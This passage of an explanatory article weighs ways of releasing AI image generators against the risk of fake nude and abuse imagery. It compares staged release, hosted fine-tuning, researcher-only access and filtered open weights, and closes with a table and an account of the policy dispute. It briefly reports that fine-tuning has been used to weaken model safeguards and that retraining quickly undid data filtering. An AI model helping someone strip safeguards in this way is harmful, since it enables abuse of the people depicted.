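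There is some hope for cooperation abroad, too. One of the two organisations behind Tse and colleagues' framework is Z.ai, which releases open-weight models. But no agreement can recall the copies people already have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models among its research priorities, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

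### Choices between open and closed

A developer has several options besides publishing all of a model or none of it. There is no generally accepted standard for choosing among them, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of rules and practice in Europe, the United States, Britain and China.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to selected testers or through its own service, and publishes the weights later. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai had security partners test the model in controlled conditions, then gave more people access through a service, and published the full weights after finishing its safety tests. The developer of an image generator could learn a great deal from users' requests at the service stage. AI Forensics' decoy app drew more than a thousand requests in a week, most of them sexual. However, the developer can protect the released version only with safeguards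 built into the weights.

Running a service costs money, and Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release is harder for small developers and academics than for large companies. Open models account for about 20 per cent of use but only 4 per cent of revenue, according to figures quoted by the Open Source Initiative, so even popular ones may bring in little money for safeguards. A strict rule could leave open releases to the few firms that can afford the preparation.

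Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model without receiving its weights. An illustrator uploads her drawings, the company trains an adapter on its own computers, and she uses the result through the company's service. The company can check the training pictures and every later request. It also keeps the adapter, so nobody can train one on a woman's ordinary portraits and then combine it with a model altered for pornography. But the illustrator has to hand over her drawings and depends on the company's prices and rules. Customers have also used hosted fine-tuning to weaken the safeguards of closed language models.

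A company can also give the weights only to approved researchers. This preserves much of the scientific benefit, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a single leak makes the model public. Meta restricted its first Llama model this way in 2023, and copies soon spread beyond the approved users.

The remaining choice is to publish a model that can't readily make explicit pictures, because the developer has filtered the training data, suppressed the ability afterwards or both. Tse and colleagues consider filtered data one of the strongest protections for open weights. Much of the evidence comes from language models, though, and may not fully apply to image generators. A dangerous technical subject can require a lot of specialised knowledge, whereas an image generator that can draw people in swimwear already has most of what it needs to draw them naked. Stable Diffusion 2 was seldom used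 for explicit images, but Creţu and colleagues needed less than an hour of training to undo most of the effect of removing children from the training data.

| Form of release | Protection against abuse | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Refusals, monitoring and correction, if the owner uses them | Researchers, small firms, adults who want lawful explicit pictures |
| Staged release | The same until the weights are out, then only what is in the weights | The developer, especially a small one, and users who have to wait |
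| Hosted fine-tuning | Checks on training pictures and requests | Customers who give up privacy and control |
| Weights for approved researchers | Good until a copy leaks | Researchers without the right connections |
| Open weights without explicit abilities | Lasts until someone retrains the model | Artists, medical illustrators and adults with lawful uses; the developer, if users leave |
| Open weights without safeguards | None from the developer | People shown in fakes, and the police and charities who deal with the pictures |

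The last row differs from the others because the harm falls largely on people who never chose to use the model. An artist who dislikes a filtered model can complain, pay for another one or retrain it. A girl whose classmates have made a fake nude of her had no say in the release of the weights and gets nothing in return for the harm.

The law can move some of this cost back to the developer. An Arkansas act of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. A large company can insure against such a claim or pay for better safeguards. But a student who would have published a model for free might decide not to, which would be a loss if the model was harmless.

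### Where the disagreement lies

Part of the dispute is about facts. American Action Forum calls the evidence for additional risk from open models limited and in some cases speculative. That may be true of some dangers, but by 2024 NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues had found a substantial added risk of sexual abuse imagery. When people argue about "the risk of open models" as a single thing, both sides can cite good evidence about different dangers.

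Nobody has measured how many people give up when the most convenient model refuses, or how long one developer's restraint delays offenders' access to a new ability. Nobody knows how well the best filtering and resistance to retraining would work when combined in a large commercial model. A developer could help answer these questions by releasing a filtered model that is clearly better than its unfiltered competitors and letting researchers study what people do with it.

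People would still disagree if they had better figures. Suppose everyone agreed that a rule would prevent 1,000 fake nudes a year and stop 100,000 adults from making lawful explicit pictures at home. Someone who regards each fake as an act of sexual abuse may readily support the rule. Someone else may agree about the abuse but believe that the state should punish those who commit it and leave the 100,000 adults alone. They also disagree about whether a developer should answer for misuse it could easily foresee, or only the person who made the picture.

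Kamachee and colleagues regard powerful open models as probably inevitable and in many ways useful. They want developers to filter, test and release these models more carefully, not to stop releasing their weights. The July letter opposes "premature restrictions" on open models, but a developer can filter explicit pictures before a release without restricting who can download the model. The two positions conflict mainly when a developer won't take such steps voluntarily and a government has to decide whether to require them.
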